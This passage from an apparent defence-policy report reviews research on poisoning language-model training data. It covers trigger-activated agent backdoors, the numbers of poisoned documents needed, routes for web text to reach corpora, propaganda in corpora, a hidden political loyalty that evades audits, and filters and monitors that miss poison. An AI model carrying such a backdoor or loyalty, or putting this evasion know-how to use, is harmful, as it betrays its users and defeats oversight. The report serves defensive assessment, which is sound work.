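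The team pretrained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of public web text. In the main runs, it poisoned 0.1% of those tokens. It then trained the models further on clean data: about 150,000 examples for fine-tuning, 9,369 pairs for preference training and 200 tasks for reinforcement learning.

The team tested two triggers, one an ordinary piece of text that could appear naturally in a user's request and the other an unusual string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. For each trigger, they wrote about 1,000 new requests and gave the model 32 attempts at each request. The table gives the results after all post-training, averaged over three runs.

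| Parameters | Trigger | Requests with at least one success in 32 attempts | Range across the three runs | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Ordinary text | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | Ordinary text | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | Ordinary text | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.6 billion | Unusual string | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | Unusual string | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.4% |
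| 4 billion | Unusual string | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 1.8% |

The 92.7% figure depends on the 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is fair for a widely used agent, but for an agent that meets the trigger once, the success rate per attempt, about 51%, is more relevant.

The two measures together also show that the backdoor worked unevenly across requests. If every request with the unusual string had the same 1.8% chance of success on each of its 32 attempts, about 44% of requests (1 − 0.982³²) should have produced at least one success. Only 10.5% did, so the successes must have clustered on a minority of requests. On the requests with at least one success, the agent issued the command in about one attempt in six. A tester who tried the right trigger on a few tasks could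 easily have missed the backdoor.

Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor, and fine-tuning made it work more often. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, the share of requests with at least one success averaged 30% after pretraining and 92% after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the model had not learned the format in which an agent receives requests. Preference training and reinforcement learning then changed the figure very little. A supplier who tested only the pretrained model could therefore have badly underestimated how often the backdoor worked.

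Ordinary testing would also have missed the poisoning. After post-training, the poisoned models never issued the command on a standard set of 300 clean requests, and they issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts on versions of the test requests without the trigger. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

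The same number of poisoned documents could also produce almost no backdoor, depending on how they were designed. Hu and colleagues tried two designs, and the table shows the stronger one. With the weaker design, the 4-billion-parameter model's result fell from 92.7% to 3.2% for the ordinary trigger, and from 10.5% to zero for the unusual string. The number of poisoned documents is therefore a poor guide to how strong a backdoor will be, unless one also knows what the documents contained and what activates the behaviour.

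### What happened with fewer documents

In these runs, a poison rate of 0.1% meant about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, running each combination once. The next table shows the share of requests for which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded after all post-training.

| Parameters | Corpus | Trigger | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
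|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | Unusual string | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | Unusual string | 0.0% | Not tested | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | Unusual string | Not tested | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | Ordinary text | 0.0% | 0.0% | Not tested |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | Ordinary text | 0.0% | 0.0% | Not tested |
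| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | Ordinary text | 0.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

In all five runs with 250 documents, the finished agent never issued the command. This does not contradict Souly and colleagues, because these documents were much shorter, averaging about 200 tokens each, compared with 1,680 in the gibberish experiment. All 250 together held about 50,000 tokens, less than a third of the text in the 100 documents that failed to plant even gibberish.

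The runs with 2,500 documents are a fairer comparison because those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, similar to the amount that planted the gibberish backdoor in every model Souly and colleagues tried. The documents planted the agent backdoor weakly in one of Hu and colleagues' four models and barely or not at all in the other three. Timing may explain part of the gap, because Souly and colleagues measured gibberish before post-training and Hu and colleagues measured the command after it. Still, the comparison suggests that making a model take a specific, harmful action requires more poisoned text than making it produce gibberish.

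The one weak success was in the 4-billion-parameter model. With 2,500 poisoned documents in its training data, the model produced the command at least once on about 14 of 1,000 requests containing the trigger, and never on the same tasks without it. The rate per attempt was 0.07%, or about one in 1,400. An attacker could not rely on that rate against a single user, but would expect a few successes a month against an agent that encounters the trigger thousands of times in that period.

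By the rule of three, zero successes in about 1,000 requests means that the true success rate for that model is probably below 0.3%. This limit applies only to the model tested, and another training run could give a different result. In the main experiment, three runs that differed only in their random starting points had success rates ranging from 24.4% to 83.5% for one combination of model and trigger. Each of the smaller amounts had only one run, so a zero could be partly bad luck for the attacker.

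### Where the share of poison still matters

The runs with 50,000 documents gave results of 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest, so the number of documents alone may not determine the outcome. The poison rate does not explain the pattern either, because the smallest model had the highest rate and the lowest result. Chance probably accounts for much of the variation, and these runs do not show whether count or rate matters more.

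For some kinds of harm, the rate clearly does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how much random corruption damages a model's general ability to predict clean text. They trained poisoned and clean versions of the same models and compared their perplexity. The relative increase, Δ, followed an approximate power law:

Δ ≈ Cεᵃ

where ε is the poison rate, and C and a are numbers fitted to the data. If a developer doubles the corpus and the amount of poison stays the same, ε halves and the damage falls by a factor of 2ᵃ. More clean text really does protect the model in this case. One effect in training data written by other AI models also depends on the poison rate.

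This is compatible with the backdoor results because a backdoor is different from general damage. Training on clean text keeps correcting the model's predictions on ordinary passages, but clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so it does little to remove the behaviour the trigger sets off. If this explanation is right, adding clean text would protect the model's general quality but do much less against a backdoor. It would also explain why benchmark scores barely changed in the poisoned models of both Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues.

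The evidence on model size is mixed too. Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose with model size in their main experiment, where every model was trained on the same amount of clean and poisoned text. They expect leading models to be at least as vulnerable, but have no results above 4 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear increase with size only for the backdoor that leaked private text, while Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of a planted preference after fine-tuning. Suppliers therefore have no good basis for claiming that a model is safe because it is large, though it is also unproven that larger models are more vulnerable.

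How long a backdoor lasts is just as hard to predict. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), Huang, Puri and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into an agent with 8 billion parameters, then trained it on a second, unrelated backdoor that they controlled. Across 115 experiments, the second round erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The others survived in some form, and in some cases the old trigger began to set off the new behaviour. When the team then trained the agent to ignore the second trigger, nearly all of the remaining original backdoors disappeared too.

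That helps a defender who does not know what an attacker has planted, but the method has limits. When an agent had two to four original backdoors at once, the second round erased only about 36% of them. Huang and colleagues also found traces inside one cleaned model that it still detected the old trigger, though it no longer acted on it. All of these backdoors came from fine-tuning, so the method may work differently on backdoors learned in pretraining.

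### What a few hundred documents have planted

The table below lists the smallest amount of poisoned data that worked for each behaviour in these experiments. These amounts are not exact thresholds, because the teams tested only a few values and used different models.

| Behaviour | Stage of poisoning | Smallest amount shown to work | Effect of later clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Pretraining | 250 documents, or 420,000 tokens (Souly and colleagues) | Not tested at this amount; survived at about 1 million tokens (Zhang and colleagues) |
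| Switching language after a trigger | Fine-tuning | 50 to 90 examples (Souly and colleagues) | Fell below 30% after training on direct counterexamples |
| Answering harmful requests after a trigger | Fine-tuning | 100 examples gave 96% success (Souly and colleagues) | Fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples |
| Answering harmful requests after a trigger | Pretraining | None; 100 million tokens failed (Zhang and colleagues) | No measurable loss of safety remained after post-training |
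| Leaking private text after a trigger | Pretraining | 100 million tokens; no smaller amount tested (Zhang and colleagues) | Survived |
| Running an attacker's command after a trigger | Pretraining | 2,500 documents for 1.4% of requests; about 500,000 for 92.7% (Hu and colleagues) | Survived |

In pretraining, a few hundred poisoned documents have been enough to plant one behaviour, producing gibberish, in models of up to 13 billion parameters that had not yet gone through post-training. Nobody has shown that so few can make a finished assistant or agent do something harmful. The agent backdoor needed about half a million documents to work reliably, and the model only had to reproduce a fixed command. Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could plant a behaviour that adapts to the situation. A secret loyalty would have to adapt in that way, and planting one took about 60,000 training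 conversations, compared with under 1,000 for a simple backdoor.

A ministry should treat 250 documents as a cautious planning figure for the web corpus, since planting a harmful behaviour there probably takes more. In fine-tuning, a hundred examples or fewer have planted both a harmless behaviour and a harmful one, and a few dozen were sometimes enough. For its own fine-tuning set, the ministry should therefore plan for 50 or fewer poisoned examples.

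## How hostile text gets into web training data

In the experiments described so far, researchers put the poisoned documents into the corpus themselves. An outsider has to put text on the web and depend on other people's software to bring it into the corpus. A crawler, the program that copies web pages, has to collect the text, an extraction tool has to separate it from the rest of the page, and the developer's filters have to keep it. Studies of real data pipelines give a rough idea of how often text gets through all three steps, and studies of propaganda show what propaganda already has.

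### Datasets that change after publication

In an early demonstration, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined ten datasets, mostly collections of captioned images, whose compilers had published lists of web addresses rather than the images. Anyone training on one of these datasets had to download the images again, perhaps years later. By then a page may have changed, or its address may have lapsed and passed to a new owner, so later users could receive images that the compiler never checked.

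Researchers estimated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large image datasets for about $60 by buying expired domains that the datasets linked to. To see whether people still downloaded the datasets, the researchers bought some of these domains and recorded requests for six months without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

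Wikipedia and Common Crawl publish copies of the pages themselves, which removes the gap between listing and downloading. But a copy can still preserve a malicious edit that volunteers remove from the live page minutes later.

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six began using hashes to check downloaded files. The team also supplied a patch for the most popular download tool and suggested that Wikipedia vary the order in which it copies pages or delay new edits. Three datasets that appeared after the paper's first release still had no hashes. Hostile text that is already on a page when the crawler arrives is a harder problem for language models.

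### From a web page to a corpus

Graf and colleagues estimated how often such text would reach a corpus. They studied public comments, which let strangers write on pages they do not own. The team posted nothing on real websites. It took pages that Common Crawl had already collected, replaced real comments with test comments, and ran the pages through the tools used for Dolma 3, the open corpus behind Olmo 3. The estimate multiplies three probabilities:

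P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment extracted) × P(page kept)

With the measured values, this is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. The last factor combines three filters, which the table separates.

| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has public comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Extraction tool keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Page passes simple rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 0.70% |
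| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The filters removed most pages, with or without the test comments. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with the test comments, and the team found no significant effect from the swap. These filters score whole pages, so a hostile comment on a well-written page tends to pass with it. Revising the comments over several rounds in response to the filters' results did not significantly improve how often they passed.

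At an overall chance of 0.13% per page, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages for 250 poisoned ones to survive on average. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider feasible with automated posting. A wide range is sensible because the estimate could be wrong in either direction. Most of the 190,000 pages would have no comments, and an attacker who avoided those would need to try only about 6,300. But only 23% of the pages with comments in a larger sample accepted them without an account. If the attacker could not post on the others, the overall chance would fall to 0.03% and the number of random attempts would rise to about 820,000.

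The calculation also assumes that the crawler visits the page after the comment appears and before a moderator deletes it. The team acknowledges that websites may defend against automated posting in ways it could not see, and that other developers' filters may give different results.

A set of 250 surviving comments would contain far less text than the 250 documents that planted the gibberish backdoor. The test comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 250 of them would hold about 12,500 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. An attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments of that length to match the experiment, which would take more than 6 million random attempts. The study therefore shows that outsiders can probably get hundreds of comments into a corpus, but not that those comments would be enough to plant a backdoor.

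Online advertising failed completely as a way to insert text, although it looks even easier than other routes because anyone can pay to place content on other people's pages. The team examined more than 1 million advertising slots on about 330,000 pages in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty because Common Crawl saves pages before their advertisements load. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most advertisements appeared, but usually in separate frames whose contents did not become part of the page's text. The little text that did become part of the page came from the advertising platform or stray code, never from an advertiser.

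Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training, which removes some kinds of poison much better than others. When Graf and colleagues had a model paraphrase poisoned pages, random characters meant to teach gibberish survived in 1.2% of them, and an artificial trigger for harmful answers survived in 6.7%. Plain claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting may therefore protect against crude backdoors while leaving most one-sided opinions in place. Graf and colleagues also suggest a more direct precaution, stripping comments from pages or filtering them separately.

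### What the surviving text did to models

The team then tested whether such text changes a model. It pretrained models of five sizes on web text that included a small share of passages favouring one company over a rival, and repeated this for three pairs of companies. It measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the chosen company than to the same statement with the names swapped. It then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples and measured again. The table shows how many percentage points higher this rate was than in a clean model of the same size.

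| Parameters | Poison rate 0.001%, after pretraining | Poison rate 0.001%, after fine-tuning | Poison rate 0.1%, after pretraining | Poison rate 0.1%, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

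At the higher rate, every model shifted by about 20 points during pretraining. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of that shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%. In the largest model, a hundred times more poison made almost no difference after fine-tuning. Each score covers only 20 test comparisons per pair of companies, so the remaining two or three points may be due to chance.

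This is good news for buyers, because the fine-tuning was ordinary and its examples did not target the planted preference. But the largest model tested had only 1.3 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences persisted through post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two studies used different data and different tests, and neither shows what would happen in a commercial model hundreds of times larger.

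For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even the lowest poison rate required roughly 520,000 tokens of text, or about 10,000 comments of average length.

### The Pravda network and the chatbot audits

The best-known suspected attempt to influence models through the web is the "Pravda" network, which the French government agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model, describes the network as more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian material in many languages and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network mostly republishes content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

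The theory that the sites exist for machines rather than human readers comes from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The group inferred this from how the network operates and said only that the network "appears" to be set up to flood language models, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. It had tested ten chatbots on 15 such claims, according to a copy of the audit in the AI Incident Database.

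Academic researchers soon disputed the result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025). They objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions, had used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and had counted some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. They queried four chatbots from Britain and Switzerland, using 13 questions, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim. Eight percent cited a Pravda site, almost all of them from Microsoft's Copilot, and only four answers used such a site to support a false claim.

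Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever exists. Almost all the citations did appear in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. However, only three of the 13 questions were broad, too few for a firm comparison, and the researchers call the audit preliminary. ISD's *Link by link* also reports that popular models rarely cite the network, although hundreds of ordinary web pages link to it.

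Two audits from 2026 found higher rates. The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, about one in six supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false Kremlin-aligned claims in about 70% of 128 answers. GDI deliberately chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage, so its figure describes a weak spot, not what users normally see. The audits asked different questions and counted different things, so they do not show that the problem has grown since 2025.

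Nearly all of this evidence concerns live web search. The chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues tested could search the web before answering, and a chatbot that cites a Pravda page most likely found it that way. GDI also blames retrieval, and Demos highlights false material on credible-looking sites where search-connected chatbots will find it. None of these audits isolates the effect of training, which would require asking the same questions with search turned off.

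If a ministry switches off web search, restricts it to approved sites, or runs the model on a closed network, the problem found in these audits should largely disappear, but these measures won't remove anything the model learned in training.

### Propaganda in the training data

There is separate, stronger evidence that propaganda has entered training corpora. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports an audit of Common Crawl that found material from the Pravda network, the Russian broadcaster RT and Glassbridge, an operation close to the Chinese government. In some cases a major open-weight model could reproduce the material almost word for word, which suggests the model was trained on it. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi counted millions of documents related to Pravda sites in public web archives and found some in datasets that were supposed to be clean.

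DFRLab concludes that the training data of language models is already compromised. This is true in that the data contains hostile text, but a model can memorise a propaganda article and still describe it as false. Showing harm therefore requires evidence that the text changed the model's answers.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl, with news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long runs of words with those articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24% for some search terms. Commercial models completed distinctive phrases from the articles 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as common phrases from the wider corpus. Messing, a co-author,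 later repeated that test on newer models and found substantially higher rates.

The team then continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, on scripted articles and gave it standard post-training in English. After 6,400 articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about the Chinese government than the original did almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Other Chinese state media and ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect. The articles came late in training, and the original model had seen little Chinese, so 6,400 articles scattered through a corpus of trillions of tokens would probably have a much smaller effect.

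Waight and colleagues compare the mechanism to data poisoning but stress that it does not require intent. They think the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional. The Chinese state wrote the articles for human readers, and other websites copied them. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked all those sites would have kept the other 88%.

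Blocking known sources is still worthwhile. The TildeOpen developers removed domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and believed that nobody had filtered training data for Russian state propaganda before. But a blocklist misses text republished on other sites, and CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* found more than 1,900 links to the network across 44 language editions of Wikipedia, which developers usually trust.

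The mix of news that developers can collect is also changing. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched the FineWeb corpora for state media and found 8.26 million English pages from outlets under Russian state control. Outlets without editorial independence supplied 39% of the English pages from all countries' state-funded or state-run media in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump mainly to independent broadcasters increasingly blocking crawlers, which most controlled outlets have not done. They applied 2025 classifications to every year, but with 2022 classifications the share still rises from 33% to 82%.

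All state media together made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025. The proportion is far higher in some languages with less text online, such as Belarusian (7.8%) and Uyghur (17.8%). A ministry that wants a model for intelligence work in such a language should ask about that part of the corpus separately, because figures for the whole corpus will not show the higher proportion.

### Data corruption as a military strategy

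*The Data Is the Target* (Probasco and Bresnick, 2026) argues that the spread of AI analysis based on large amounts of data makes corrupting that data a possible military strategy. The US military uses the Maven Smart System for tasks that include targeting decisions in the conflict with Iran, and Russia, China and Israel are adopting their own AI systems to support decisions. As commanders rely more on such systems, adversaries have more to gain by corrupting the data behind them.

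*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), written for the Israeli research institute INSS, covers the poisoning of training datasets, pretrained models and the sources from which a system retrieves information. The primer contrasts poisoning with ordinary propaganda, which works only if people read it. Poisoned text can influence an officer who never sees it, through a summary or recommendation from a system that trained on it or retrieved it.

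Some of this writing considers poisoning as a weapon for the writer's own side. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, from West Point's Lieber Institute, discusses covert American operations against adversaries' military AI and warns that the same methods could damage US surveillance, targeting and logistics systems. Its examples include software that misreads terrain after training on contaminated data, which differs from a backdoor in a language model. *Attacking Big Data*, also from the institute, considers whether such an operation would break the international rule against intervening in another state's affairs. It concludes that the answer depends on what the attacker intends to achieve, not on whether the data is public or private.

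As of early December 2026, there is no public record of anyone poisoning a deployed military model. The closest documented case is the pro-government slant that Waight and colleagues measured in commercial chatbots. One of these was ChatGPT, a version of which runs on GenAI.mil. Nobody has shown that anyone created that slant on purpose or that it has affected a military decision.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none exists. Armed forces have good reasons to keep such an incident secret, and a backdoor whose trigger has never appeared would give them nothing to report. Carlini and colleagues found no signs that attackers had exploited lapsed addresses in two image datasets, but they had the original images from one of the datasets to compare with the current ones. A ministry using a proprietary model has no clean original for such a comparison.

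## How well automated filters find poisoned examples

A developer without a clean copy of its corpus to compare against has to search the data itself for poisoned examples. Routine quality filters are not designed to detect them. Several research teams have tested how well filters can find poisoned examples, and the results range from nearly perfect to no better than chance.

### What the filters look for

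The simplest filters compare how often each word appears in the suspect dataset and in a trusted one, then flag examples containing words that are unexpectedly common in the suspect dataset. This works against a backdoor whose trigger is a rare string, because the attacker has to repeat the string in many examples.

Statistical filters look for outliers. A separate model turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The filter treats these lists as points in space and searches for a small group set apart from the rest, or for single points that are easy to separate from their neighbours. The filter can catch poison that contains no odd words, but only if the poisoned documents differ from clean ones in a way the embedding captures.

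A language model can also act as a judge, scoring how suspicious each example is. Because a judge evaluates meaning, it may flag an example in which an assistant encourages violence in ordinary words. But it can only flag something visible in the example, and its score depends on what the reviewer told it to look for.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried all three approaches on fine-tuning data and confirmed that word counts and a language-model judge stop standard poisoning attacks. They set one version of the word filter to wrongly flag 5% of an ordinary dataset, which is tolerable for 52,000 examples but not for a web corpus.

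### A loyalty to one politician

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* describes the most relevant test for a defence ministry, because its poisoned examples planted a loyalty in the model. Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen-2.5-Instruct at 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. They wanted the model to encourage extreme acts such as political violence or sabotage, but only when the user already held extreme views and the act would help one particular politician.

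The training set had 60,237 conversations written by AI models. The assistant displayed the loyalty in about 65% of them. The rest were near misses, in which the user was not an extremist or supported someone else, and the assistant refused. On new conversations, all three models showed the loyalty in about 70% of the cases where it was supposed to appear. They also showed it in at most 2.5% of cases where the user was not an extremist and at most 1% where the user supported a different politician. The near misses reduced these errors, since a 7-billion-parameter model trained without them misfired in 22% and 19% of those cases, respectively.

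For comparison, Lamerton and Roger gave the 7-billion-parameter model a simple backdoor, in which a set phrase produced a fixed sentence about the politician. Its success rate jumped between 640 and 832 training examples and reached 100% by 896, so the loyalty took about 67 times as much data. They attributed the difference to the complexity of the behaviour. The simple backdoor was also conspicuous at first, appearing in 21% of tests without the trigger after about 1,000 examples. That rate fell to 1% only by 16,000 examples. An attacker may therefore need many more examples to keep a backdoor hidden than to make it work, which gives a filter more to find.

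Lamerton and Roger tested the finished models with five methods, such as asking the model whom it served or writing the first words of a confession for it to complete, and collected 30 answers per method from each model. No method detected the loyalty when the auditor did not know the politician's name, even if the auditor knew what activated the loyalty. When the auditor knew the name, detection rates ranged from zero to 17%, depending on the method and model.

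Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with the model under test, did better when it knew both the politician and the activating condition. It brought out the loyalty in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three models. But the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had no planted loyalty, gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of its conversations.

An auditor could in principle try every plausible politician under every plausible condition. Testing 100 politicians under 100 conditions, with 20 conversations per pair, would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search too expensive. A government could probably afford one of that size, but could not be sure its list included the condition the attacker chose.

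### A model that rates training conversations

Searching the training data worked better than questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger mixed poisoned conversations into WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, at three rates. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, rate 100 random conversations from each mix on a scale from 1 (completely fine) to 5 (very concerning). Its instructions did not mention loyalty or politics.

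| Poison rate | Poisoned conversations expected in a sample of 100 | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned conversations among those rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12.5 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 6.3 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3.1 | 3 | 1 |

Lamerton and Roger diluted the poisoned data with clean conversations while keeping the amount of poisoned training roughly constant, and the loyalty still appeared in 56% to 65% of the cases where it was supposed to.

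In each sample, the monitor gave its top rating to two clean conversations, about 2% of the clean total, and to between a third and a half of the poisoned conversations. These estimates are rough because the counts are very small. One poisoned conversation out of three, for example, is compatible with a true proportion from 6% to 79%. Lamerton and Roger nevertheless conclude that data monitoring finds poisoned samples reliably and provides "a primary line of defence".

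That optimism depends on poison rates of 3% or more. In the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model, roughly one document in a million was poisoned (250 in total), so a random sample of 100 would have had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing any of them. If the same 250 were in a corpus of 15 billion documents, the chance would fall to 1 in 600,000, and a better monitor would hardly help because the sample would almost never contain a poisoned document.

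### The case for having a model read everything

Lamerton and Roger have a good reply, which is that a single flagged example is enough to start an investigation. The argument becomes much stronger if the monitor reads the whole dataset instead of a sample. Suppose it recognises each poisoned document with probability r, independently of the others. With k poisoned documents, the chance that it flags at least one is

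1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

Even a poor monitor would almost always raise an alarm if the data contained 250 poisoned examples. An alarm is practically certain if the monitor detects a third of poisoned examples on average, as in the test. The chance is 99% if it detects 2% and 92% if it detects 1%.

Cost is no longer a serious obstacle either. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists a price of $0.10 per million input tokens, with half off for batch work. The older model that Lamerton and Roger used costs ten times as much, according to Anthropic's *Claude 4.5 Haiku*. Google Cloud charges $0.375 for Gemini 3.7 Flash in batches until the end of December 2026. It has charged $4.00 for Gemini 4 Argon, a more capable model, since December 1. The table applies these prices to a web corpus and to a fine-tuning set of 50,000 examples of 200 words each.

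| Model | Price per million input tokens | 15 trillion tokens | 50,000 fine-tuning examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, batch | $0.05 | $750,000 | $0.67 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, batch | $0.375 | $5.6 million | $5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, batch | $0.50 | $7.5 million | $7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4.00 | $60 million | $53 |

The instructions and the model's answers cost extra, and at 50 tokens each per document, they would bring the total for Claude Haiku 5.5 to just under $1 million. A developer could also train a much smaller model to imitate a good judge. The model that labelled every page in *Essential-Web v1.0* had half a billion parameters, and its agreement with other annotators was within 3% of that of a model 64 times its size.

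False alarms remain a bigger problem than cost. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, the monitor would wrongly flag 300 million documents in a web corpus. Gemini 4 Argon could reread them for about $1.2 million, but it would have to clear nearly all of them to leave few enough for people to review.

A single flagged example is also weaker evidence of poisoning in a web corpus than in post-training data. In post-training data, a conversation where the assistant urges a user towards political violence is hard to explain innocently. Many web pages also urge political violence, and most of their writers had no AI model in mind. Lamerton and Roger's argument is therefore much stronger for a fine-tuning set, where a ministry could have several different models read everything for less than $100.

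The formula assumes that the monitor has a separate chance of recognising each poisoned document, but documents from one attacker may all share the same disguise. A monitor that cannot recognise one of them may then miss all 250.

### Poisoned examples that look ordinary

Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested filters on poison of this kind in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*. In their scenario, a developer fine-tunes a model on examples contributed by the public, and one contributor wants the finished model to reveal other people's contributions. Such a leak would be serious for a model trained on sensitive military text. The poisoned examples were on topic and contained nothing harmful. With 50 of them in the data, an outsider could extract 8.8% of other contributors' questions almost word for word from one 14-billion-parameter model, up from 2.4%.

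The filtering test used 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 clean ones, all about mathematics. Furukawa and Oprea measured each filter by its F1 score, which combines precision (P), the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, with recall (R), the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Scores range from 0, for a filter that catches nothing, to 1, for a perfect filter. The score is high only when both of its parts are high, so a filter cannot do well by flagging everything or by flagging only one obvious case.

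The best result was 0.378, from an outlier detector that looked only at the answers. Its precision was 37% and its recall 39%, so it missed about 61 of the 100 poisoned examples, more than the 50 that had been enough to increase leakage. The researchers had also given the detector an advantage by setting it to flag 2% of the examples, the true poison rate, which a real reviewer would not know.

Furukawa and Oprea tried three outlier detectors on the questions alone, the answers alone, and both together. Five of the nine combinations caught no poisoned examples. A language-model judge, which checked each example against criteria including relevance, safety and privacy, scored 0.024. It caught about four poisoned examples, and only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, compared with 1.9% if examples had been picked at random.

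The results probably differ from those of Lamerton and Roger's monitor because the poisoned examples were different, rather than because of the judge. Lamerton and Roger's conversations openly encouraged violence, so a monitor asked a general question about concerning content was likely to flag them. Furukawa and Oprea's examples were harmless individually, and the damage came from what the model learned from them together.

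### Poison spread over several training stages

A supplier may check the data for each stage of post-training separately. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found that this can give false reassurance. They planted a backdoor that made models of 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters answer harmful requests after a trigger. When they poisoned 90 of 24,500 fine-tuning examples, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training then reduced that rate to almost zero, so the backdoor appeared to be gone.

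In the smallest model, Sanderson and colleagues poisoned about 23 fine-tuning examples and then 1% of the preference pairs, and the backdoor worked every time. When they poisoned only the fine-tuning data and then used clean preference data, the poison had no effect, even with nearly eight times as many poisoned examples. When they poisoned only the preference data, at a rate of 1.5%, the backdoor worked 93% of the time. They present this as evidence that splitting a fixed amount of poison across both stages makes an attack stronger, but they add percentages of two datasets of different sizes, so the number of poisoned examples was not fixed.

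When the second stage was reinforcement learning guided by a reward model (a separate model that learns from preference pairs how to score answers), poisoning either stage alone had almost no effect, but poisoning both produced a working backdoor in the larger models. A supplier who tested each dataset by training a model on it alone could therefore have approved both.

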